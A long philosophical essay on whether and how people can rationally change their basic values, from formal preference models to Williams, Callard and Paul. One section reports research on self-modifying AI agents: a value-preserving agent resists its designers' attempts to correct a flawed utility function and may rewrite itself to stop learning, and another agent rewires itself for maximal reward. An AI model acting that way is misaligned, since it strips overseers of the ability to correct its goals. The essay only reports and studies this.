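If the surgeon has to start from the standards she has, sooner or later she will use them to judge themselves. Yudkowsky defended doing this in 2008, in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. He begins with the question of why we should expect the future to resemble the past, and shows with an example that observations do not settle what to expect. Someone draws nine balls from an urn, of which three are red and six are white. If she began by thinking that every proportion of red balls was equally likely, the probability that the next ball is red is

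(3 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 4/11

If she knew that the urn started with ten balls of each colour, it is

(10 − 3)/(20 − 9) = 7/11

She has seen the same nine balls in both cases, but she should expect white in one and red in the other.

Yudkowsky also imagines creatures who think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. When asked why they keep reasoning in a way that always fails, they reply that it has never worked before. He doesn't think an argument that assumes nothing could refute them, because only a mind that already reasons in some way can follow an argument. He recommends that we question all our assumptions, including our ways of reasoning, with the best reasoning we now have. If one of them fails, we should change it and then look at everything again. Worrall would eventually stop arguing and assert his basic principles, whereas Yudkowsky would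 keep examining his even while using them.

The obvious objection is that this is circular, and Yudkowsky admits that he reasons in a loop, since he trusts past experience partly because trusting it has worked in the past. If that is allowed, it is hard to see what is wrong with trusting a sheet of paper that says "Everything on this sheet is true" and then gives a false mass for a helium atom. Yudkowsky answers that we have no plausible explanation of how believing the sheet could connect anyone's beliefs to actual helium atoms. We do have one for learning from experience, because natural selection would have eliminated creatures who learned the opposite lesson from everything that happened to them. He has to use his present beliefs to tell these cases apart, and he relies on common sense rather than an exact test. He accepts that people determined to believe the sheet will say that they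 are reflecting too.

This is a better answer than it may seem, because a standard can fail when people apply it to itself. Yudkowsky observes that religious people who lose their faith begin to doubt while they still believe, for example when they notice that the prayers of very good people go unanswered. Similarly, the surgeon might notice that following the rule she learned in training, to distrust any choice that flatters her, makes her feel superior to her colleagues. The rule would then give her a reason to distrust it. Ross might point out that if she then drops the rule, she loses her reason for dropping it. But she could keep a weaker version, or ask whether the rule has been good for her patients.

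The charge of circularity is harder to answer for values than for beliefs. Yudkowsky can explain why learning from experience tends to produce true beliefs. We could also explain why people want status, perhaps because those who wanted it had more surviving children, but that wouldn't show that status is worth wanting. Caligula's standards, like the sermons, would pass if he used those same standards to judge them.

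The surgeon can still discover, by questioning her standards, that she was wrong about how her ambition affects her patients, or that two of her standards conflict. If she finds no such problem, she has no reason yet to change them, though she might find one with her next patient.

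## Formal models of preference change

A mathematical model of changing preferences has to hold something constant, because a model in which anything could change at any time would predict nothing. Some economists hold people's tastes constant. Other theorists hold constant the way people weigh considerations, or a ranking of the preferences themselves. These models all look like versions of the fixed view, but they support it only if the constant part is something in people and not merely a convenience for the modeler.

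### Constant tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977) argue in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. The title is an old saying that there is no disputing about tastes, which people usually take to mean that argument cannot change them. Stigler and Becker instead propose that we don't argue over tastes for the same reason we don't argue over the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

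Their first example is music. The more good music someone hears, the more she tends to want, and this looks like a change of taste. On their account, she wants musical *appreciation*, which she produces from her own time and skill:

M = f(t, S)

Here M is the amount of appreciation, t is the time she spends listening, and S is her skill, which grows with education and earlier listening. Her tastes are a fixed function U(M, Z), where Z is everything else she enjoys. Suppose she once needed two hours to get as much out of a string quartet as she now gets in half an hour. Because the same appreciation now takes a quarter of the time, she chooses more of it.

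Heroin has the opposite effect. Each use makes later euphoria harder to produce, so the price of euphoria rises and the addict gets less of it. If he is unwilling to cut back much when the price rises, he takes more heroin even though he gets less euphoria. Similarly, Stigler and Becker explain changing fashions by a constant desire for social distinction. When other people gain distinction, a person's own falls, and he has to do something new to recover it.

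This last explanation fits the surgeon uncomfortably well. After fifteen years, more of her rivals are publishing, and each conference talk brings her less distinction than it used to. She may have turned to routine patients because the nurses' respect now takes less effort to earn than other surgeons' respect. But an economist could just as easily assume that she has always wanted a clear conscience and has become better at noticing what patients need. To choose between these explanations, we would need to see how she responded when the time or effort each activity required changed. If conferences moved online and took half the time, we would expect her to go back to them if she was seeking distinction.

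Stigler and Becker admit that they cannot prove their thesis directly, and say that economists should choose between stable and changing tastes by asking which assumption gives more useful results. Assuming stable tastes forces economists to look for changes in prices and incomes instead of giving up and saying that tastes have changed. This is a good reason to adopt the assumption as a research method, but little reason to believe that the surgeon's tastes have stayed the same. If economists may always add another hidden good for her to want, they can describe almost any change of heart as a change in prices.

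In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli take the view that some preferences change fundamentally, and not only because people learn more about how to get what they already want. They also treat preferences as mental states that cause choices, whereas many economists use "preference" as shorthand for a pattern of behaviour. If preferences are only shorthand, it makes little sense to ask whether a person's tastes really changed or she just learned more, provided that both descriptions fit what she does.

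### Constant weighing

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from*, let preferences change but keep constant the way a person weighs the properties of her options. At any time, only some properties are *motivationally salient*, meaning that she forms her preferences by focusing on them. Let M now stand for the set of salient properties. Her preferences are *property-based* if there is a single ranking ≥ of sets of properties such that, for any options x and y and any M that is psychologically possible for her,

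x ≿ᴍ y if and only if {P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P}

The left side means she likes x at least as much as y when M is salient. The ranking on the right is her *weighing relation*. To predict her preference, we list the salient properties each option has and see which list ranks higher.

Suppose the surgeon has three job offers. A private clinic offers good pay and status, a district hospital offers good pay and useful work, and a research institute offers status and useful work. Her weighing relation, from best to worst, is:

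1. pay, status and usefulness
2. status and usefulness
3. pay and usefulness
4. usefulness
5. pay and status
6. status
7. pay
8. none of these

Her preferences then depend on what she is focusing on.

| Salient properties | Her preferences |
|---|---|
| Pay and status | Clinic, then institute, then hospital |
| Pay and usefulness | Hospital, then institute, then clinic |
| All three | Institute, then hospital, then clinic |

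In the first row, for example, usefulness does not count, so the institute has only status and the hospital has only pay. Status ranks above pay, so the institute comes second, ahead of the hospital. Each job comes first in one row, although her weighing relation never changes.

Dietrich and List also use this model to explain why people's preferences switch back and forth. A man trying to give up alcohol may stay out of a bar because he knows that, once inside, the pleasures of wine would become salient and he would want to drink. Learning can't easily explain such switches, because he would have to learn something about wine whenever he entered a bar and forget it when he left.

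They prove that preferences are property-based exactly when two conditions hold. First, a person is indifferent between options that have the same salient properties. Second, if more properties become salient, her preference between two options that have none of the added properties stays the same. The proof assumes that if two sets of properties can each be salient, the properties they share can also be salient on their own. The second condition implies that if neither of two jobs would bring the surgeon any status, thinking about status will not change which one she prefers, and this could turn out to be false.

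Whether we could refute the model depends on what else we assume. Dietrich and List point out that if at most three properties can be salient at once, an option can have one of only 2³ = 8 combinations of them. A surgeon who ranked nine jobs without ties would refute that version of the model. But if we could invent a new property for every job in every situation, such as "being the clinic, as it seems on a Sunday", a single weighing relation could fit any preferences. We could make only the Sunday properties salient on Sundays and rank them to match whatever she preferred that day, then do the same for Mondays.

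Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dietrich and List on reasons* raises a related problem. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which the colour of the cup is the only salient property could also predict that she will choose the coffee. We could rule this model out by defining a salient property as one that gives the person her reason, but then we would need to know her reasons before we could use the model to find them. In practice, we could serve the coffee in a blue cup and see whether she still chose it, but we would have to repeat this for every property that might matter.

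If a few independently chosen properties predict a person's preferences in new situations, the weighing relation may be something we have discovered about her. Even then, it isn't clearly separate from her first-order values. Dietrich and List themselves say we could reinterpret it as a stable preference between options as she perceives them. For example, a surgeon who ranks usefulness above status simply cares more about useful work than about status.

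The model also leaves out the change that matters most to her. If she once put status above usefulness and now puts usefulness above status with both in mind, her weighing relation has changed. Strohmaier and Messerli note that the model also does not cover people who form a preference where they had none. Dietrich and List could leave some sets of properties unranked, but they would still need to explain how a person comes to rank them.

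### Rankings of preferences

To model a change in someone's preferences, we could give her a ranking of preference rankings. According to Haret and Wallner's *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021), the economist Amartya Sen suggested in 1977 that we can understand conflicts among preferences this way. Jeffrey's formula compared two preferences about a pair of operations, but we can also rank complete orders. Ignoring ties, there are six ways to order the surgeon's three jobs. She may now have an order that puts the clinic first, yet rank every order that puts the hospital first above that one.

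She might not always rank the six orders the same way. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak preference about preferences should not automatically override a strong first-order one. For example, a mild wish to be the sort of person who prefers the hospital might not justify choosing a career she would hate.

Haret and Wallner rank the separate comparisons within an order instead. They adapt a well-known theory of how to revise beliefs, called AGM after the initials of its three inventors. Suppose the surgeon starts with

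clinic ≻ institute ≻ hospital

and her old teacher convinces her that the hospital is better than the clinic. She cannot just add this to her other preferences, because she would then be going in a circle, with the clinic above the institute, the institute above the hospital and the hospital above the clinic. She has to give something up:

- If she ranks "clinic above institute" as the more important comparison, she keeps it and ends with hospital ≻ clinic ≻ institute.
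- If "institute above hospital" is more important, she ends with institute ≻ hospital ≻ clinic.
- If the two are equally important, she drops both, and no longer has a preference between the institute and either of the other jobs.

The institute could therefore end up last, first or unranked, depending on how she ranks the two comparisons. For longer orders, she starts with the new preference and everything in the old order that does not conflict with it. She then goes through the remaining comparisons from most to least important, adding those at each level unless they would create a circle.

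Haret and Wallner prove that any method of revision that meets certain rationality conditions works as if such a ranking guided it. This does not show that people have the ranking in their heads. We could infer it from several of the surgeon's revisions, but we would learn something about her only if it also predicted later ones. The ranking need not be fixed either, because Haret and Wallner allow a different one for each preference order she might start from.

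They also assume that the surgeon must accept the new preference her teacher recommends, and the ranking only determines what else has to change. But she would first want to know whether her teacher was right. The philosopher Grüne-Yanoff points out that both AGM models and those based on probability theory work by preserving consistency. The surgeon could also be consistent by ignoring her teacher's advice.

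### A painter and a pill

None of these models determines when someone would choose to change her own values. Suppose a painter can take a pill that would make her love accounting. She will become an accountant if she takes it and go on painting if she refuses. A life of painting scores 10 by her present values, and a life of accounting scores 4. Accounting would score 15 by the values she would have after the pill.

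If she judges both lives by her present values, she compares 10 with 4 and refuses the pill. If she judges each life by the values she would have while living it, she compares 10 with 15 and takes it. She knows the same facts and has the same present values in both cases.

To compare 10 with 15, she has to assume that a point on her later scale is worth as much as a point on her present one. Decision theorists usually treat the size of a point as arbitrary. If we halved all her later scores, her choices after becoming an accountant would stay the same, but accounting would score 7.5 and she would refuse the pill. We would need some other way to compare the two scales, such as how happy or fulfilled she would be. She does not have this problem if she uses only her present values, since 10 and 4 are both on her present scale.

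The economist Douglas Bernheim and three co-authors proposed a compromise in 2021. In their theory, people choose worldviews that shape their preferences. They judge future outcomes partly by the worldview they have now and partly by the one they expect to have, and a trait called mindset flexibility determines how much weight each gets. Applied to the painter, if her later values get a weight of w, the pill scores

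4(1 − w) + 15w = 4 + 11w

This is more than 10 if w exceeds 6/11, or about 0.55. People may well differ in this trait. But if we saw only that she took the pill, we couldn't tell whether she was very flexible or expected to love accounting even more than we thought. We also can't infer from the weight how flexible she ought to be. The philosophers L. A. Paul and Richard Pettigrew have written about how to choose for a future self with different values.

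### Which agents keep their values

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied a general version of the painter's choice, with a view to AI systems that might learn to rewrite their own goals. Their model agent has a *utility function*, which gives what happens at each step a score from 0 to 1, and the agent can replace this function at every step. They compared three rules for evaluating the future, which we can apply to the painter.

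| Rule | Whose values she uses | What she expects to do after the pill | Score with the pill | Score without it | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Her later values | Accounting | 15 | 10 | Takes it |
| Ignorant | Her present values | Painting | 10 | 10 | Doesn't mind |
| Realistic | Her present values | Accounting | 4 | 10 | Refuses |

A hedonistic agent would not stop at accounting. Everitt and colleagues prove that its best plan is to adopt a utility function that gives the top score of 1 to everything that could happen. If each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1, its total score is then

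1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

No plan can score higher. A hedonistic painter would similarly prefer a pill that made her delighted with anything, including never painting again.

An ignorant agent uses its present values but overlooks that new values would change its behaviour. It is therefore indifferent to changing them and might do so by accident. A realistic agent foresees the change in its behaviour. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts by choosing the best plan, all its later actions will also be best by its original utility function. It may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, for example to think faster. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent changes itself only when it expects a definite improvement. Everitt and colleagues don't need this assumption, so their result holds even if the agent breaks ties at random.

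The realistic rule is much like the composed view, since the agent judges a change in its values by the values it already has. But the proof depends on two assumptions that often fail for people. First, the agent's utility depends only on its other actions and what it observes, not on its utility function. So it cannot have the surgeon's wish to care less about prestige, except as a means to something else. Second, the agent's surroundings do not respond to a change in its values. The painter might take the pill, even judging by her present values, if a rich uncle promised her favourite museum a fortune for it. The surgeon's patients may also trust her more if they can tell that she has stopped caring about awards.

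Keeping one's values is not always good either. Everitt and colleagues note that if the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If the designers meant the agent to change its utility function as it learned what to value, it may rewrite itself to stop learning.

### The benefit of refining one's values

People often want to learn more about what they value. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that such learning has a positive expected benefit under certain conditions. Its example is a tree grower and a baker who both want the same rare orange. If they divide it, one person's gain seems to be the other's loss, until they realise that the tree grower wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind.

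The theorem for one person begins with her best option, A. She then thinks of two ways of carrying it out, with values u₁ and u₂. It assumes that:

1. Her present value for A equals the value she expects to give it after thinking, so U₀(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]. Here E means the expected value, and q is the probability that she would carry out A in the first way.
2. She thinks there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.
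3. She thinks both ways are possible, and the thinking costs her nothing.

The larger of two numbers is never less than a weighted average of them, and it is greater whenever they differ and both have some weight. So

E[max(u₁, u₂)] > U₀(A)

Before thinking, she could choose only the mixture. Afterwards, she can choose the better part.

Suppose the surgeon gives the hospital job a value of 6 and her other offers no more than 5. She could do the job with or without teaching, and before thinking about it she considers each equally likely. There is a 50% chance, she thinks, that teaching will matter to her, in which case one version is worth 8 and the other 4. Otherwise, both are worth 6. Her expected value after thinking is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7, so she expects to gain 1. If she loses more than that by thinking, she should take the job without doing so. London and Mohseni show that, if further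 thought brings smaller and smaller gains, she should continue only while the expected gain is at least as great as the loss.

Refining her options may also spare the surgeon from weighing her values against each other. She is torn between research and her ward, but she might realise that studying how to make routine operations less frightening would be better for her patients than her present work and more interesting than the rare cases. She could then choose it without deciding how much weight each value deserves. London and Mohseni prove only that she has some chance of finding such an option, provided she hasn't already ruled it out.

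The theorem depends heavily on its first assumption. The surgeon can rely on her later values because she does not expect them to be higher or lower, on average, than her present ones. The assumption would fail if she expected a month among flatterers to make the clinic seem better than she now thinks it is. It also fails for the painter's pill, because the painter now gives accounting a score of 4 and knows that she would later give it 15.

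London and Mohseni say that their theorem is about making a person's existing commitments more precise, not transforming them. It gives the surgeon a reason to find out what she likes about the hospital job, but she cannot use it to show that she would be better off if she stopped caring about prestige altogether.

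## Whether a basic value can be changed for a reason

People sometimes come to care about something new, rather than just understanding better what they already cared about. Suppose a first-year student who has always liked dance music signs up for a class on classical music. She finds symphonies long and dull, but she would like to love them. Three years later she skips lunch to pay for concert tickets and listens to string quartets for their own sake. She now has a new final end, and it is hard to explain how she could have acquired it for a reason.

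If her love of music followed from what she already valued, she only worked out what she had been committed to all along, and nothing basic changed. If it did not follow, nothing she cared about gave her a reason to acquire it, and she caught it much as she might have caught a cold. We can set out the dilemma like this:

1. A person adopts a new final end for a reason only if she has that reason before she adopts the end.
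2. She has a reason to adopt the end only if she could reach it by reasoning from what she already values.
3. If she could reach it in that way, it was already implicit in her values, so adopting it is not a basic change.
4. So nobody changes a basic value for a reason.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them. In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, Adrian Piper argues that followers of Hume face this kind of problem, because their theory gives people no rational way to criticise or revise the ends they happen to have.

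### Williams on internal reasons

Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1979) gives the best-known argument for something like premise 2. A reason is *internal* if a person has it only because of her own motives, and *external* if she would have it whatever her motives were. Williams calls the set of a person's motives S, in which he includes loyalties, projects, emotional habits and ways of evaluating things, as well as desires.

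He counts many kinds of thinking as deliberation from S, including fitting several aims into one week, deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more, and working out what would make an evening entertaining. By imagining an outcome more vividly, a person can also lose a desire for it or gain a new one. The student may therefore have an internal reason to learn to love music before she loves it, for example because she admires her grandmother, who played the viola, and is tired of evenings that are all alike.

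Williams contrasts this with Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of deliberation would lead him from his present motives to enlisting. His family must mean that he has an external reason. Williams argues against them roughly as follows:

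1. If family tradition is a reason for Owen to enlist, it must be possible for him to enlist because of it.
2. The tradition cannot move him by itself, since it was supposed to be a reason even while he had no wish to enlist. He would have to come to believe that it is a reason.
3. In coming to believe this, he would gain a new motive, and he would have to gain it by thinking correctly.
4. If he could reach the new motive by thinking correctly from his old ones, the reason was internal after all. If he could not, he had nothing to reason from.

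This supports premise 2, but Williams's broad account of deliberation makes premise 3 doubtful. If imagination can give the student a desire she never had, it is odd to say that her old values already contained it. The conclusion would matter much less if we defined whatever she can reach by good deliberation as implicit in her old values, because a student who came to love music for its own sake for the first time would then not count as having changed a basic value.

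### Strawson's regress

Galen Strawson (1994) makes an argument with a similar structure in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*. People act as they do because of how they are, so to be ultimately responsible for what she does, a person must be responsible for how she is. She must have chosen to be that way, and she could choose only by some principles, P1. To be responsible for P1, she must have chosen them too, by earlier principles P2, and so on without end. Strawson quotes Nietzsche, who compared the ambition to be ultimately responsible for oneself to Baron Münchhausen's attempt to pull himself out of a swamp by his own hair.

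Both arguments rely on the fact that people need something to choose by. Strawson's argument, unlike the dilemma of value change, also requires them to have chosen it. The student never chose to admire her grandmother. That may reduce the credit she deserves for her love of music, but her admiration can still be a reason to take the class. Strawson himself says that people can change how they are in certain respects, though not in a way that makes them ultimately responsible for how they are. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, denies that even responsibility requires self-creation.

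Strawson's regress shows that nobody could have reasoned her way to all her values. A person's first values come from heredity and early experience, and any reasoned change has to start from them.

### Making an end more specific

Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins argued that people deliberate about ends as well as means. For example, someone who wants an interesting holiday usually knows how to book a train but not what would count as an interesting holiday for her. Henry Richardson develops this idea in *Rational Deliberation of Ends* and responds to the worry that her choice of specifics must be arbitrary. He argues that she should specify the end in whatever way best fits all her other ends, and that a trained perception of her situation will help her see which of them are at stake.

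Suppose the student began with a vague wish for something beautiful in her life. She could have made it more specific by taking up painting or hill walking. But she has a good ear, she shares a flat with a cellist, and she hates the cold, so music fits best. This counts against premise 3, because she reasoned from what she valued even though nothing in the vague wish pointed to string quartets.

Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, doubts that specification reaches final ends at all. A man choosing a tie to go with his suit need not ask whether he should wear a suit. Likewise, the student has decided what form beauty should take in her life, but she has not considered whether to care about beauty. She may also stop caring about beauty in general and still love quartets, which would then no longer be a way of specifying anything. Richardson's standard of best fit raises the further question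 of how much each of her other ends counts, because how well music fits depends on this, as it did in the models of reflective equilibrium.

### Wanting something to care about

Schmidtz denies premise 3 in a different way. He describes a *maieutic end*, which is an end a person achieves by coming to have other ends. The term comes from the Greek word for midwifery. A teenager who wants to settle on a career has a maieutic end, and so does the student if she is restless and wants something to be devoted to.

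Schmidtz distinguishes a person's reasons for choosing an end from her reasons for pursuing it. Suppose a student chooses to cultivate a love of music because it would give her something to be devoted to. Once she loves music, she listens for the sake of the music and no longer needs her original reason. If she had been listening only to impress a boyfriend, she would have lost her reason to listen when they broke up.

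Schmidtz argues that a person need not keep pursuing an end for the reason she chose it. For example, he may have nurtured his own love of writing partly because people who love to write do well at research universities, but it doesn't follow that he will stop wanting to write when he retires. Whether people's reasons change in this way is a psychological question, and ordinary experience suggests that they often do.

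He also tries to show that every end in the system can be justified. People begin with an instinct to survive. They have a reason to find things to live for, because doing so strengthens their will to survive. Once they find such things, they also have a reason to survive so that they can pursue them. This circle explains how each choice can serve another end, but it works equally well for a fanatic who lives for his cause.

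So Schmidtz needs a way to compare ends. He suggests asking whether an end suits a person's talents, whether it is demanding without being overwhelming, and whether it leaves her able to care about other things. He imagines a chess grandmaster who is completely satisfied with chess, partly because he can no longer care about anything else. His satisfaction does not show that he chose well, since he might have had more to live for.

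These are sensible questions, but the student answers them from values she already has, such as her wish to be good at what she does. Her restlessness also gives her a reason to love something, but not Schubert in particular, since she could have satisfied it by building model ships. If a friend asks her what is so good about Schubert, "I needed something to love" would explain little.

### Learning from experience what matters

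The philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks people can learn what matters from experience, much as they learn facts. In the fifth week of the class, a slow movement unexpectedly moves the student, and she takes this as evidence that such music is worth hearing. She did not work out its value from anything she already wanted, so Millgram's account gives us a reason to reject premise 2.

She may not be able to say what she has learned. *Beyond Words* makes this point about someone who comes to love Shakespeare by watching the plays. He has experienced their value for himself, which is perhaps the best reason to think them great, but he may not yet be able to explain what is great about them.

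A defender of premise 2 will reply that the student already valued being moved and has only discovered another way to get what she wanted. That is plausible for the first slow movement, but less so after three years, when she cares about the difference between two performances that move her equally. We could still credit her with a very general desire, such as one for worthwhile experiences. But a desire that general would fit almost anything she might have come to love, so it would barely explain why she came to love quartets.

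Misleading experiences are a harder problem for Millgram. If the student's friends always bring champagne to concerts, she may enjoy the evenings and wrongly attribute her enjoyment to the music. She can check by listening alone and sober, and by trying a different recording. She can learn what she is enjoying this way, but she needs further experience or some of her other values to judge whether it deserves a large place in her life.

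### Acting on reasons one does not yet grasp

The music student example comes from Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018). As Katsafanas (2019) retells it in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, one student wants only a good grade and would be happy to get it without appreciating anything. Another, whom Callard calls an *aspirant*, also wants the grade and may promise herself chocolate for reaching the end of a symphony, but she would refuse any shortcut to the grade that did not also help her appreciate music.

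The aspirant cannot truthfully say that she is listening because music is valuable in itself, since she does not love it that way yet, or that she is listening for the grade, which is her classmate's reason. Callard concludes that the aspirant acts on a *proleptic reason*. One side of it appeals to her as she is now, and the other reflects the person she is trying to become. Thomason's review of the book, *Aspiration*, quotes Callard's description of the aspirant's grasp of the good as "inchoate, anticipatory and indirect". The aspirant also knows that her idea of the good is not quite right. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard denies that such reasons are internal, because learning to value something new is not a way of satisfying the values one already has. She therefore rejects premise 2.

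Wolfson objects in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that this reason combines an ordinary reason the student has with a reason she does not have, so giving the two a single name does not give her the one she lacks.

Katsafanas thinks ordinary reasons are enough to change a basic value. He used to hate running, but he ran because he liked being outdoors, clearing his head and having a challenge. As running became easier, he noticed unexpected pleasures, such as a sense of control over his fatigue, and eventually he loved running itself. He had sufficient reason to continue at every stage, though the reasons changed. He also points out that reasons often combine without simply adding up. A good athlete wants opponents who might beat him and also wants to win, and nobody thinks this calls for a new kind of reason. Finally, people rarely understand their aims completely. The student can at least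 say that people she respects love this music and that she wants to find out why.

Katsafanas seems right that the student needs no special kind of reason to keep going to class. Callard adds that the student treats her boredom as a sign that she is missing something, and would think she had failed if she ended up loving only the chocolate. But an ordinary wish to learn from people who hear more in the music than she does could explain this too. Williams allows that someone who trusts an authority may act for a reason he cannot state, though Williams calls such cases secondary. The student need not trust her teacher blindly, because if she starts to find the easier pieces he recommends rewarding, she has some evidence that he is right about the harder ones.

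On this reading, premise 2 still holds and premise 3 is false. The student's trust, curiosity and admiration gave her good reasons to begin, and she ended up with a love that was not part of any of them.

Ruth Chang would reject premise 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reports her view that when a person's other reasons do not settle what to do, she can give herself a further reason by committing to one option. If the student has equally good reasons to study jazz and to study classical music, she might commit to classical music and so gain a reason she did not have before. Many philosophers doubt that people can create reasons by an act of will. Even if they can, Chang's account applies only where the student's other reasons leave the choice open, so it could not justify a change that her existing values oppose.

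### Choosing an experience that will change one's preferences

The student can drop the class in any week, but some changes come in one large step. L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person something she could learn only by having it and also changes her core preferences. Paul's main example is becoming a parent. For the student, it might be leaving university for a conservatory where people play, study and argue about music all day.

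Decision theorists usually tell people to score each possible outcome, multiply each score by its probability and add up the results. Paul thinks the student cannot do this, because she can't score a life of music without knowing what it would be like for her, and the life itself would change how she scored it. Paul doesn't think every big decision is like this. In *Transformative experiences* (2015), a discussion of her work, she says she is undecided about whether the decision to have a second child is. A student who had grown up in a cathedral choir might already know enough about a life of music for the conservatory to be an ordinary choice.

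Critics reply that the student could know the experience would be good without knowing what it would be like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience that they cannot describe, so it seems rational to look. Paul answers that someone who relies on other people's reports is not choosing based on what the experience would be like for her. She suggests that the student could choose the conservatory to discover who she would become. But that gives the student as much reason to enter a convent. Callard in effect makes this point when she objects that Paul has no way to value one discovery above another.

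Richard Pettigrew proposes that people give some weight to the values of their past, present and future selves. Where a person can't predict her future values, she can look at what happened to others who made the same choice. Suppose two thirds of students who enter the conservatory come to score the life at 10, and the rest score it at 4. The average is 8. The student's scores might then be:

| | Past self | Present self | Future self, if she takes this option |
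|---|---|---|---|
| **Conservatory** | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| **University** | 5 | 6 | 5 |

If she gives her past, present and future selves weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the conservatory scores

0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.0

and university scores 5.6, so she stays. If she swaps the weights of her present and future selves, the conservatory scores 6.2 and university 5.3, so she goes.

In effect, Pettigrew lets values a person does not yet have count as reasons, which premise 2 forbids. Paul objected in 2022 that he treats a person's future selves like other people whose wishes that person must consider. Paul also doubts that we can compare scores from different selves, a difficulty that arose with the painter's pill. Pettigrew tries to match the scales to each other, but it is an open question whether anyone can do this.

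The student also needs a reason for her weights. If she favours her future self because she cares now about how her life will go, the weights come from a value she already has. If the right weights are the same for everyone, they are a fixed standard, and we need an explanation of what makes them right. The scores in the table also leave out how she would come to love music, so hypnosis that produced the same love just as reliably would get the same total.

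### Opting, converting and drifting

In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, Edna Ullmann-Margalit does consider how people change. She says that a person *opts* when they make a decision that they know is irreversible and will transform their beliefs and desires. The person also keeps thinking about the option they rejected. If the student opts for the conservatory, she may spend years comparing her life with the one she would have had at university.

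A person who *converts* also knows that her life is about to change, but she feels that she has no choice. The student might hear a Mahler symphony and walk out certain that she must give her life to music. Converts typically come to see their old lives as wrong or wicked, and she might despise the songs she used to dance to. A person who *drifts* makes many small decisions without noticing that they add up to a big one. The student might put on a classical station while she studies, keep it on for three years, and then realise that she has stopped listening to anything else. Moving can have a similar effect. According to Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that emigrants' values change to fit the society they join.

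Ullmann-Margalit expects that people who opt are guided by reasons, while people who convert are moved by causes and psychological motives. But she doubts that anyone can opt rationally in the usual sense. The student would have to judge both futures by her current beliefs and desires, which Ullmann-Margalit calls "the prison of [her] present rationality base", although either future might replace them. The student's general rules of rational choice need not change. She might try to get the most of what she wants both before and after the choice, even though she wants quite different things afterward.

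Ullmann-Margalit advises breaking the decision into small, reversible steps. The student could spend a summer at the conservatory before giving up her place at university. This seems wise, but people can also make a large change in small steps without ever deciding to. To benefit from her summer, the student has to stop at the end of it and ask where she is heading, and she should ask while she still has friends who are not musicians.

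Conversion and reason also may not be opposed. 王 (2024), in *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External Reasons and Ethical Life"), agrees that conversion is a different mechanism from deliberation, but argues that it can make a person aware of real facts about value. If so, the student at the Mahler concert may have discovered a reason that she could never have reached from her old motives. This would answer Williams, who assumed that Owen could come to see the matter rightly only by deliberating. But recruits to cults also feel certain that they have finally seen the truth, so we need some test other than the convert's certainty to tell discovery from delusion.

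### Telling reasoned change from manipulation

Suppose the student's professor, worried about falling enrolment, secretly hypnotises her to love classical music. She would skip lunch to buy concert tickets, just as she does after three years of study. Most people would say that she learned something by studying, but that the professor tampered with her by hypnotising her.

On the composed view, she can judge the process by the values she had before it. If she would have agreed to it fully understanding how it worked, it was not manipulation. The class passes this test and the secret hypnosis presumably fails. But the test is too strict for some good changes. A bigot might refuse any process that would make him less bigoted, because he could see where it led. The test may also be too lenient, since a lazy student might have agreed to the hypnosis. Nobody would have wronged her, but she still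 wouldn't have come to love music for a reason.

Asking her afterwards is no better. If the professor is thorough, he will make her delighted to have been hypnotised.

A more promising test is whether her new love depends on what the music is like. The hypnotised student would have loved a recording of a refrigerator if the professor had put it on the list, but the student who took the class would not. Conversion and drift can also pass this test. If the Mahler symphony overwhelmed the convert because of how it develops, and a bad one would not have moved her, she was responding to something in the music. The drifter may have begun by accident but now have good reasons for continuing. Even the hypnotised student could acquire reasons later, if her love came to depend on what she heard.

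We still have to say which features of the music count. A cleverer hypnotist could make her respond precisely, but only to loudness. On the composed view, she can object to this only from her other values, for example because she wants music to reward attention and loudness does not. The hypnotist could remove that value too, and then she would have no objection. Other people could still say he had manipulated her, but they would be judging by their own values.

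On the fixed view, she would keep at least one standard that the professor could not remove without destroying her as an agent. If agents necessarily aim to make sense of their own conduct, for example, she can ask whether she has a true explanation of why she loves this music. The secret hypnosis fails this test as long as she does not know about it, because any explanation she gives will be false. But if the professor confesses and she is still delighted, she has a true explanation and can make sense of herself. A fixed standard would have to require more than a true explanation to show that something is wrong with her new love.

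### How deep a change can go

If the fixed view is true, the student could in principle replace every first-order value she has and still judge whether the change was an improvement by a standard she had accepted throughout. The composed view does not guarantee her such a standard. But the standard helps her only where it ranks one set of values above the other. A requirement of consistency or intelligibility might count against her old tastes if they rested on a confusion, but it probably does not rank quartets above dance music.

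On the view that the standards we use to revise our values are made of our other values, any value can change, but we need to keep some values to judge a change in the others. Suppose a woman comes to love quartets between eighteen and twenty-one, and still cares about friendship and being moved. If music has given her more of both, her earlier self would have to agree that the change was for the better. If she had lost those values too, she could still call the change an improvement, but only by standards her earlier self did not share.

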